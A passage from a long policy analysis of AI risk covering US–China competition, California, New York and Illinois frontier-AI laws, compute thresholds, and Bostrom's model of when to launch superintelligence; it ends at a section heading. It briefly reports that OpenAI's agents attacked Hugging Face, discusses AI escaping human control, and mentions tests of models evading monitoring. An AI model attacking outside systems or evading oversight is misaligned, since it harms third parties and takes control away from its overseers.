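There is good evidence that the Chinese government would use AI to restrict freedom. It already runs a high-tech surveillance state and has used AI to repress the Uyghurs. But repression inside China doesn't depend on who builds powerful AI first. Amodei accepts that even if rival powers had equally good AI, each could still use it against its own people. An American lead would help people in China only if the United States could use it to limit what their government did.

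The threat to people elsewhere is plausible but much more speculative, because it depends on AI giving its owner decisive military or political power. Amodei also worries that democratic governments and AI companies could misuse the same tools, though the Chinese Communist Party concerns him most.

The claim that Chinese AI would be less safe is harder to assess. China has regulated some AI services more tightly than the United States has. Since August 2023, companies have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion. Much of the regulation concerns political content, and it requires services to uphold "core socialist values". The rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, and a model that avoids forbidden political topics might still be very good at hacking.

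Chinese officials have also acknowledged larger dangers. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In a 2024 safety framework, the country's cybersecurity standards committee warned that AI might one day seek power and compete with people for control. Later that year, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements make it harder to argue that Chinese leaders don't understand the risk, though they are weak evidence of what Chinese companies do.

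Zhipu's release is evidence against Chinese caution, because the company made freely available an ability that an American developer had held back. But American companies have had serious failures too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. We can't tell from either country's record how a Chinese company would behave if it were the first to build AI that could escape human control.

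### Whether China is racing for the same goal

The House chairs write that America is racing to build "Super Intelligence", while Beijing wants market share and lasting dependence on Chinese technology. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described the approach as combining cheap exports with close ties that make customers stay. In August 2025 the State Council also published a plan to spread AI throughout the economy.

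Some Chinese companies do have the more ambitious goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company aims for artificial general intelligence. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who thinks that China's leaders turned to cheap open models because they were more limited at the frontier. If he is right, their current strategy reflects their limits as much as their goals, and better chips might change it.

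How much a safety measure would set the United States back depends on China's goal. If China is competing for customers who want cheap models that work well enough, a pause in training the most powerful models would do little harm to the American position. Rules that made every American model more expensive to use would do much more. The United States would lose more of its lead by pausing if China is trying to build superintelligence. American officials can't be sure which goal will matter in two years, since the Chinese government could change its priorities if it saw superintelligence within reach.

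### Rivalry as a reason for restrictions

People who worry about China don't always want lighter rules. The House chairs use the rivalry to argue for new restrictions on American businesses. Their investigation began in April 2026 and looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American systems.

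According to Smalley, the chairs make 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a programme to build American open-weight models and an AI "bill of materials", which would record the components in an AI product.

The chairs' reasoning is close to the case for precaution. A House committee warned in 2012 that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but telephone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think Chinese AI models will be even harder to remove, because developers can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from. They therefore want to act before the harm is certain, while adoption is still fairly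 easy to reverse. Someone who accepts this argument about Chinese models can't dismiss it for AI in general merely because nobody has proved the harm.

The chairs themselves say that the United States has no open-weight alternative as good at the same price, so the restrictions would also leave some companies paying more or using a worse model. Anthropic has given up business through a restriction of its own. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world with majority owners based in China or other restricted regions.

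It is less clear that the chairs' restrictions would prevent misuse. The chairs cite breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. Barring American contractors from using such models wouldn't stop criminals from downloading them. An equally capable American open-weight model could help the same criminals, and its developer couldn't recall it either. Congress is nonetheless considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Rivalry can therefore lead a government to restrict a rival's models while promoting domestic ones that could be misused in the same way.

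### Whether talk of a race creates one

Critics of the race argument say it helps create the race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the rivalry partly to a story in which whoever first reaches human-level AI wins and everyone else loses. In the race model, if such a story convinced two teams with enmity of 0.5 that losing would be as bad as a disaster, their enmity would rise to 1. If neither team knew its own or the other's capabilities, the risk of disaster would then rise from zero to 50%, although neither had become more capable.

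The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built more of its own. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful, and the United States had been ahead.

Calmer language might help by reducing enmity, but it would not end the competition over AI. American companies also race one another for customers and investors, and China would want advanced AI for its economy and armed forces even if no American politician mentioned a race.

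### Agreements that both sides can check

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. That is more cooperation than Cowen thought possible in 2023. But the agreement doesn't limit development, and Trump said at the meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

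A limit would need a way to detect cheating. In January Amodei was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but thought countries might agree to restrain its use for bioterrorism, and he cited the treaties against biological weapons as a precedent. But the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it.

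In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare methods of verification. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* combines this preparation with extending the American lead, to gain time to manage the risks and leverage over China. The two aims are compatible as long as the United States doesn't use its lead as a reason to put off an agreement and China doesn't see the effort to extend that lead as proof that America won't make one.

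Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could count chips and watch data centres. They would find it much harder to tell what each computation was for. A limit on chips would also become looser over time as developers learned to do more with fewer of them.

Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators an employee's access to each company, which would reveal much more. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But neither government would want to give the other's inspectors that kind of access to its best models. Such access could also be dangerous, because in the race model, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities. A visible commitment to full precautions lowers it to 12%. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a developer had taken the agreed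 precautions without disclosing how capable its model was. That will be difficult, because testing a model for dangerous abilities also reveals how capable it is.

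## Laws and federal policy in the United States, 2024 to 2026

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state legislature passed it that August. The bill shifted the argument from precaution in general to particular duties for AI companies. Most of its opponents said it would cost too much or achieve too little, but some also denied the risk from AI, occasionally in the same interview.

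The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. At the time, these two thresholds were close in dollar terms. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million.

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and publish a safety plan. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would report safety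 incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

Under SB 1047, a violation that hurt someone or put the public in imminent danger could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the fines could reach $10 million and then $30 million. The supporters' FAQ *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* stresses that developers would assess their own models and would not need official approval. The bill therefore combined required testing with liability, rather than creating a licensing system.

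### Start-ups, open models and growth forecasts

The clearest denial came from Anjney Midha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) said that legislators had become preoccupied with "entirely non-existent concerns". He compared AI models to databases and called the fear that they would go rogue largely science fiction. He also said that attackers were already using AI to work faster and on a larger scale, which is a real concern even if the types of attack are old. The rest of his case was that the bill would drive start-ups out of California, cause open-source research to collapse and make America fall behind its adversaries.

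In its formal letter to Wiener, which was more careful, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the security of Californians "a laudable goal" but put the bill's benefits to the state at "essentially nil", partly because federal law already bans biological weapons and large cyberattacks. This objection concerns Δp, and someone who thinks the risk is high can make it. But like Andreessen's appeal to existing laws, it relies on punishing attackers afterwards, whereas SB 1047 would have made developers check beforehand whether a model could help attackers.

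Legislators could fix some of the problems the letter raised. Andreessen Horowitz objected that company officers would have to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury, that competitors could get safety reports through public-records requests, and that developers would need to be able to shut down models they no longer controlled. The version that passed four weeks later dropped the perjury clause, exempted the reports from public-records law, and limited the shutdown requirement to models the developer still controlled.

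The letter's claim about start-ups was weaker. The $100 million threshold applied to what a company spent on training one model, but Andreessen Horowitz argued that it would catch start-ups because several had raised more than that amount. A second threshold, of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, applied to the further training of a model that the bill already covered. Andreessen Horowitz warned that at least three existing models exceeded it, but those models had used that much computing in total. According to the supporters' FAQ, no model at the time was large enough for the bill to cover.

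The objection about open models was stronger. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can retrain it, so the company has to predict what strangers might do with it. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* described the bill as "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. Its signatories added that safety researchers depend on open models, so the bill might reduce safety. Supporters replied that developers could still publish any model that their tests showed to lack the most hazardous abilities. That reply is fair for most models, but the most capable open models are the most likely to fail such tests.

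Andrew Ng, who in 2015 had compared AI risk to overpopulation on Mars, also campaigned against the bill. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he called it an attack on open source and on innovation in general. He now emphasized the harm he expected from the bill, though he may still have denied the risk.

Business groups pointed to large estimates of AI's economic value. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could eventually raise annual GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion. It also cited McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce when it asked for a veto. C is only the part of this value that the bill would have prevented. Even a 1% reduction in McKinsey's lower figure would have meant a loss of $26 billion a year, but neither group's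 figures show whether SB 1047 would have reduced that value by 1%, a thousandth of that, or not at all.

Supporters didn't have an estimate of the compliance cost either. Anthropic told the governor that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. According to the FAQ, leading developers were already doing much of what the bill required. If so, compliance would have been cheap, but the bill would also have changed less than its supporters hoped. It would have mattered most later, if competitive pressure had led a company to drop its voluntary precautions.

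Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out small ones. That doesn't fit well with how the large companies responded. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill. IBM fully opposed it, Google wanted amendments, and Meta had concerns. The House Science Committee Democrats made a subtler version of the point in a letter to the speaker of the state assembly, arguing that if only a few major companies had to comply, those companies could gain influence over the regulators. They also complained that the bill dealt with "speculative misuse", which questions the evidence for the risk without quite denying the risk.

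### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, for reasons that had little to do with denying AI risk. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

His main objection was to the threshold. He thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones it covered. He also complained that it set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system for something risky. Both complaints can be valid, because size is only a rough guide to danger. But the obvious way to address the first is to cover more models, which would have made the bill even less popular with the start-ups.

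Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". That is reasonable for harms that have already occurred, and he had just signed over a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI. But evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe may come too late to prevent it, which is also a problem with Thierer's five conditions. California's next law was partly meant to produce better evidence sooner.

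### Three narrower laws

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but mostly leaves the choice of precautions to them. The law imposes no duty of reasonable care and doesn't ban the release of a risky model. The California State Assembly's privacy committee noted in an early analysis that, unlike SB 1047, the bill didn't require developers to be able to shut a model down.

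Legislators narrowed the bill further. A later analysis by the California State Assembly committee lists changes they made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's thresholds.

New York and Illinois followed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison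 Foerster.

| Law | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Take reasonable care, test before release, keep the ability to shut down, undergo yearly audits, report incidents within 72 hours | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
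| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, undergo yearly audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the fines alone are a weak deterrent. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers may matter more, because outsiders would otherwise struggle to find out whether a company was following its own plan.

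The case for laws like these resembles the case for waiting to learn more. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they act late. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, because it requires companies to disclose what they do and lets the state check. They think California still needs better evaluation, fuller incident reports, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. Disclosure keeps options open with little burden, but only if legislators act on what they learn.

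### What compliance has cost

Very little public evidence shows what these laws cost. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. The available figures are mostly projections for other kinds of rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* discusses California's cost estimate for its rules on risk assessments and automated decisions, which the state based on an assumption about what fraction of businesses the rules would cover. Those rules apply to many ordinary businesses, while SB 53's main duties apply to a handful of AI companies, so the totals can't be used to estimate SB 53's cost.

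Suppose a company needs 20 extra people to comply, at $500,000 a year each. That comes to $10 million a year, or 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $10 billion. With these invented figures, the expense is small for the largest companies and noticeable for the smallest ones covered. The revenue threshold exempts companies below it, which helps explain why legislators raised it.

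None of this includes losses from products that companies delay or abandon, which Sam Peltzman measured for the 1962 drug law. SB 53 doesn't require companies to get approval before releasing a model, so any such loss is probably much smaller than the one Peltzman found, but nobody has measured it.

Critics would reply that the main burden comes from the number of laws rather than any one of them. Adam Thierer counted more than 500 state AI bills, according to Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*. One in Hawaii would have adopted the precautionary principle by name, put the burden of proof on innovators, and provided for regulation "even if the supporting evidence is speculative". *The high price of regulating AI*, an article the R Street Institute republished, treats the turn to state laws as a rejection of permissionless innovation. That fairly describes the Hawaii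 bill but not SB 53, under which a company can still release what it likes when it likes.

The three frontier laws also overlap a great deal. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will usually satisfy California's 15-day rule too. Complying with three similar laws therefore costs less than three times as much as complying with one, though the savings might not extend to fifty different laws.

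### Preemption and campaign money

The federal government mostly argued that precaution would do harm. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He suspected that incumbents who asked for safety rules wanted them for their own benefit, as Andreessen had argued in his point about bootleggers. Vance said that safety concerns still mattered, but that governments should concentrate on the opportunity.

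America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is more mixed than the speech. It tells agencies to look for rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related funding. But it acknowledges that researchers poorly understand the inner workings of frontier models, and it calls for research on interpreting and controlling them. Under the plan, the government would also test frontier models for national security risks and tighten screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Those measures would be pointless if catastrophic risk were zero, so the White House evidently thought some precautions were worth having if they didn't slow companies down.

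In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, and on July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban in that year's defence bill but failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois went ahead with their AI laws.

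A single national standard would cut the cost of complying with many different state laws. But the 2025 moratorium would have removed state protection without putting a federal standard in its place. Anyone who defended it on the grounds of compliance costs therefore also had to show that the state laws achieved almost nothing, or that Congress would soon pass something better.

Both sides then began spending on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light national rules. An early target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Some of the advertisements attacked his past work for the data company Palantir instead of his AI law, so the contest was a poor test of what voters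 thought about precaution. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

Sums like these are indirect evidence of what a rule would cost. A donor who spends tens of millions of dollars to prevent a rule presumably expects it to cost more than that. But donors may be worried about stricter laws later, and a loss to investors isn't the same as a loss to society. If a rule mostly shifts money from one company to its competitor, society loses much less than the first company's investors do.

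### Trump's four positions in the autumn of 2026

The Washington Examiner reported that three weeks after his "hoax" post of September 14, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In the CBS interview in early November, Trump accepted guardrails, provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

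Both November statements accept that there is a risk to manage but object to the cost of managing it. They are compatible if "robust" means costly, since someone can favour incident reports and oppose licensing. Trump didn't specify which rules he meant, so his position could be almost anything from support for SB 53 to opposition to all regulation. His worry about China hardly changed across the four positions, so they don't amount to a conversion.

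### When the most capable models fall below the threshold

SB 1047 and SB 53 both define frontier models by computing power. This is convenient for regulators because developers know roughly how much computing power a model will need before training it, but can only test its abilities afterwards. In December 2026, however, computing power proved a worse guide to capability than many people had assumed.

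On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure covers all stages of training. One reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

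Under SB 53, a developer that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, but it has to publish reports and disclose incidents only for models that are themselves above that level. Anthropic could therefore have to report on one model but not on another that is nearly as capable. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

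Midha correctly predicted in 2024 that better algorithms would soon make the threshold obsolete, but he wrongly expected it to cover many more models and crush start-ups. Cheaper chips do push more models over a fixed threshold, because companies can afford more computing. But better algorithms let companies build equally capable models while staying below it, and this effect was stronger for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security has held up well, though he was thinking of small, specialised models rather than some of the best general ones.

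Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objects. When the company's draft of a federal safety bill circulated in October, Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Here he is arguing about cost and design, not denying the risk. The draft would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

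On November 30 Sacks added that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations was about a hundred times below the level of leading models and would burden smaller developers, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercut the comparison with leading models, at least for Anthropic. The point about smaller developers still holds, because at the chip prices used above, 10²⁵ operations cost only about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. A revenue condition like the one in SB 53 would spare those start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company that built something dangerous.

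McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That counts somewhat against the suspicion that the proposal is meant to hurt competitors, although a rich company can bear the same duties more easily than a poor one. A lower threshold would also become outdated. If the computing needed for the same abilities fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years.

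Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt shared limits based partly on it. In reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and explained the drawbacks. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities, because later training had improved them. A limit on loss alone might also push developers to do more later training, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine outside evaluators inside each company with tests of what a model can do, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to building its successors.

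Those tests would track the danger more closely, but they cost more and can't be run until the model exists. A law could use a computing power threshold to decide who has to run them, as long as someone kept the threshold up to date. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise its threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million condition would have stayed and might still have exempted many efficient models. Under SB 53, state officials can recommend a new threshold, but only the legislature can change it.

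## Bostrom's 2026 case that long delay costs the living more

State laws like SB 53 hardly delay AI development, but a pause of several years would. Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed argument that such a pause could do people alive today more harm than good. Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, still thinks the danger may be large, but he doubts that reducing it is worth a very long wait, at least for people already alive.

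Bostrom first weighed speed against safety in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He estimated that every second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is 10 million years, he concluded that, on an impersonal view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

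The essay gave a different answer for the person-affecting view. People alive today gain nothing from a safe future that arrives after they die. Bostrom wrote that if technology might let some of them live for a very long time, someone who holds this view has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that they die of old age first. His 2026 paper works out that part of the argument, so it is less of a reversal than it looks.

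### Where the 97% comes from

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the effects on people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will. He prefers this to some writers' comparison with Russian roulette, because anyone who declines to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes that superintelligence would cure ageing as well as disease. Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract in February 2026 under the same title.

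His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If AI cured ageing, Bostrom assumes, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

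(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true as long as the risk, x, is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the cutoff would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the cutoff would be 67%.

Life expectancy is an average, so a small chance of very long lives can offset a large chance of immediate death. At a risk of 97%, the average is 42 years, all from the 3% of cases in which everyone lives for centuries. In the other 97%, everyone dies immediately. Scott Alexander's gambler, who bets everything every day, has high average winnings for the same reason. When readers challenged the figure, Bostrom replied that it shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading.

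The cutoff also assumes that a successful launch is certain to bring the longer lives. This assumption matters less than one might expect, because the gain in lifespan would be so large. If success had only a one-in-ten chance of curing ageing and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, the cutoff would still be 77%. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would be 25%. The uncertainty matters much more to someone who gives less weight to the distant future.

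### How long to wait for safer AI

Waiting can make the launch safer, so Bostrom next asks how long people should wait. In this model, safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people die of other causes at a rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to an average remaining life of 40 years.

Suppose the risk is 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 45%, which raises the survivors' chance of a very long life by five percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them loses a 50% chance of that life, which on average lowers everyone's chance by 1.25 points. The gain is much larger than the loss, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 20%, another year gains two points and loses two (2.5% × 80%), so waiting longer has no net benefit.

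The exact rule in Bostrom's appendix is to launch when the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. With 10% progress a year, r is 0.105 and the launch point is 18.6%. These are some of the waits that follow:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
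|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, that is too slow to make up for the deaths during the wait, and the model favours launching at any risk below 69%. At 90% a year, the risk should fall to about 1% before launch, but research achieves that in less than two years. Waits are longest at rates in between. From a starting risk of 50%, the longest is about ten years, when progress is about 8% a year.

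The death rate in this model is much too high for short delays. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths among eight billion people, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8%. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive now are fairly young and will die decades from now. Realistic death rates rise as today's population ages. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, using these rates in the same rule lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to between 17 and 20. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait grows from eight months to roughly ten years. The reasoning still holds, but many of the short delays in the table depend on this simplification.

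### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three steps. The table shows how each step changes the wait when the starting risk is 50%:

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
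| Also, life after AI is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Also, people are averse to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting future years of life lowers the 97% cutoff for launching now rather than never. At 3% a year, 40 more years are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 more years about 33, so the cutoff drops to 44%. If success had only a one-in-ten chance of curing ageing, the cutoff would drop further, to 7%. Some readers complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary but said his fuller models don't depend on it much, and he was right. At a 3% discount rate, even immortality would raise the cutoff only from 44% to 45%.

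The prospect of a better life after AI makes people more impatient to launch it, but only up to a point. With 10% progress a year and the same discount rate, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching at once if the risk was above 34%, because people who want that life should first improve their chances of getting it. A higher discount rate lengthens the wait if AI only makes life longer, but can shorten it if AI also makes life better. If life becomes twice as good, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7 (again starting at 50% risk, with 10% progress a year).

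Bostrom models risk aversion with the same kind of formula as Jones and sets γ at 0.26, a number he takes from studies of how people value longer life. This makes the model only slightly more cautious, and the risk at launch in the 10% case is still about 21%. He acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. But with γ at 0.26, a person would accept up to a 40% chance of death for that doubling, which most people would surely refuse too. People may also feel differently about a gamble that could kill everyone they know than about a choice between medical treatments.

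### Speed first, then a pause

In the models so far, safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to speed up once researchers have the finished system, because they can study it directly and use it to help with the work. He therefore separates the time before the system exists from the time when it exists but is not yet widely deployed. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the second period and by 25% over the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

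Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause once it arrives. In one scenario the system is five years away, and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. The best pause is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%.

Many of the recommended pauses last exactly 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumes progress slows. The result that a pause should last months or a few years therefore comes largely from a schedule he chose without measurements to support it. If a system took ten years to understand, the best pause would probably be longer. The model also places all the risk at launch, so it leaves out any damage a system could do while researchers study it.

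The system may still be unsafe when a short pause ends. In the case that starts with a 50% risk, the risk is still about 20% after the 1.3-year pause. Launching is then the better choice under the model because the risk would fall too slowly to justify the deaths from further waiting.

Bostrom also lets the planner reach the first stage sooner. In the same scenario, the best plan is then to skip all five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch. The risk at launch rises from 20% to 26% because nobody has done the earlier research, but at the model's high death rate, about 12% of the population would live until the launch instead of dying before it. This supports racing to build the system only if whoever builds it can then pause. A company with rivals close behind might save five years and then be unable to pause.

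The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. If other medical advances cut the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds by the time the system arrived, the pause in the 50% case would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. If people merely expected such advances within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in death rates around the system's arrival is more likely than a sudden fall, since weaker AI could spread biological weapons or provoke a war, while new medicines need years of trials.

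One reader objected that Bostrom models a medical breakthrough without estimating how likely it is, though it could greatly change his conclusions. Others asked why he ignored cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would favour waiting longer, but he thought progress on ageing had been slow and few people would sign up for cryonics. He gave no numbers, so the objection about likelihood remains unanswered.

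### Letting tests decide

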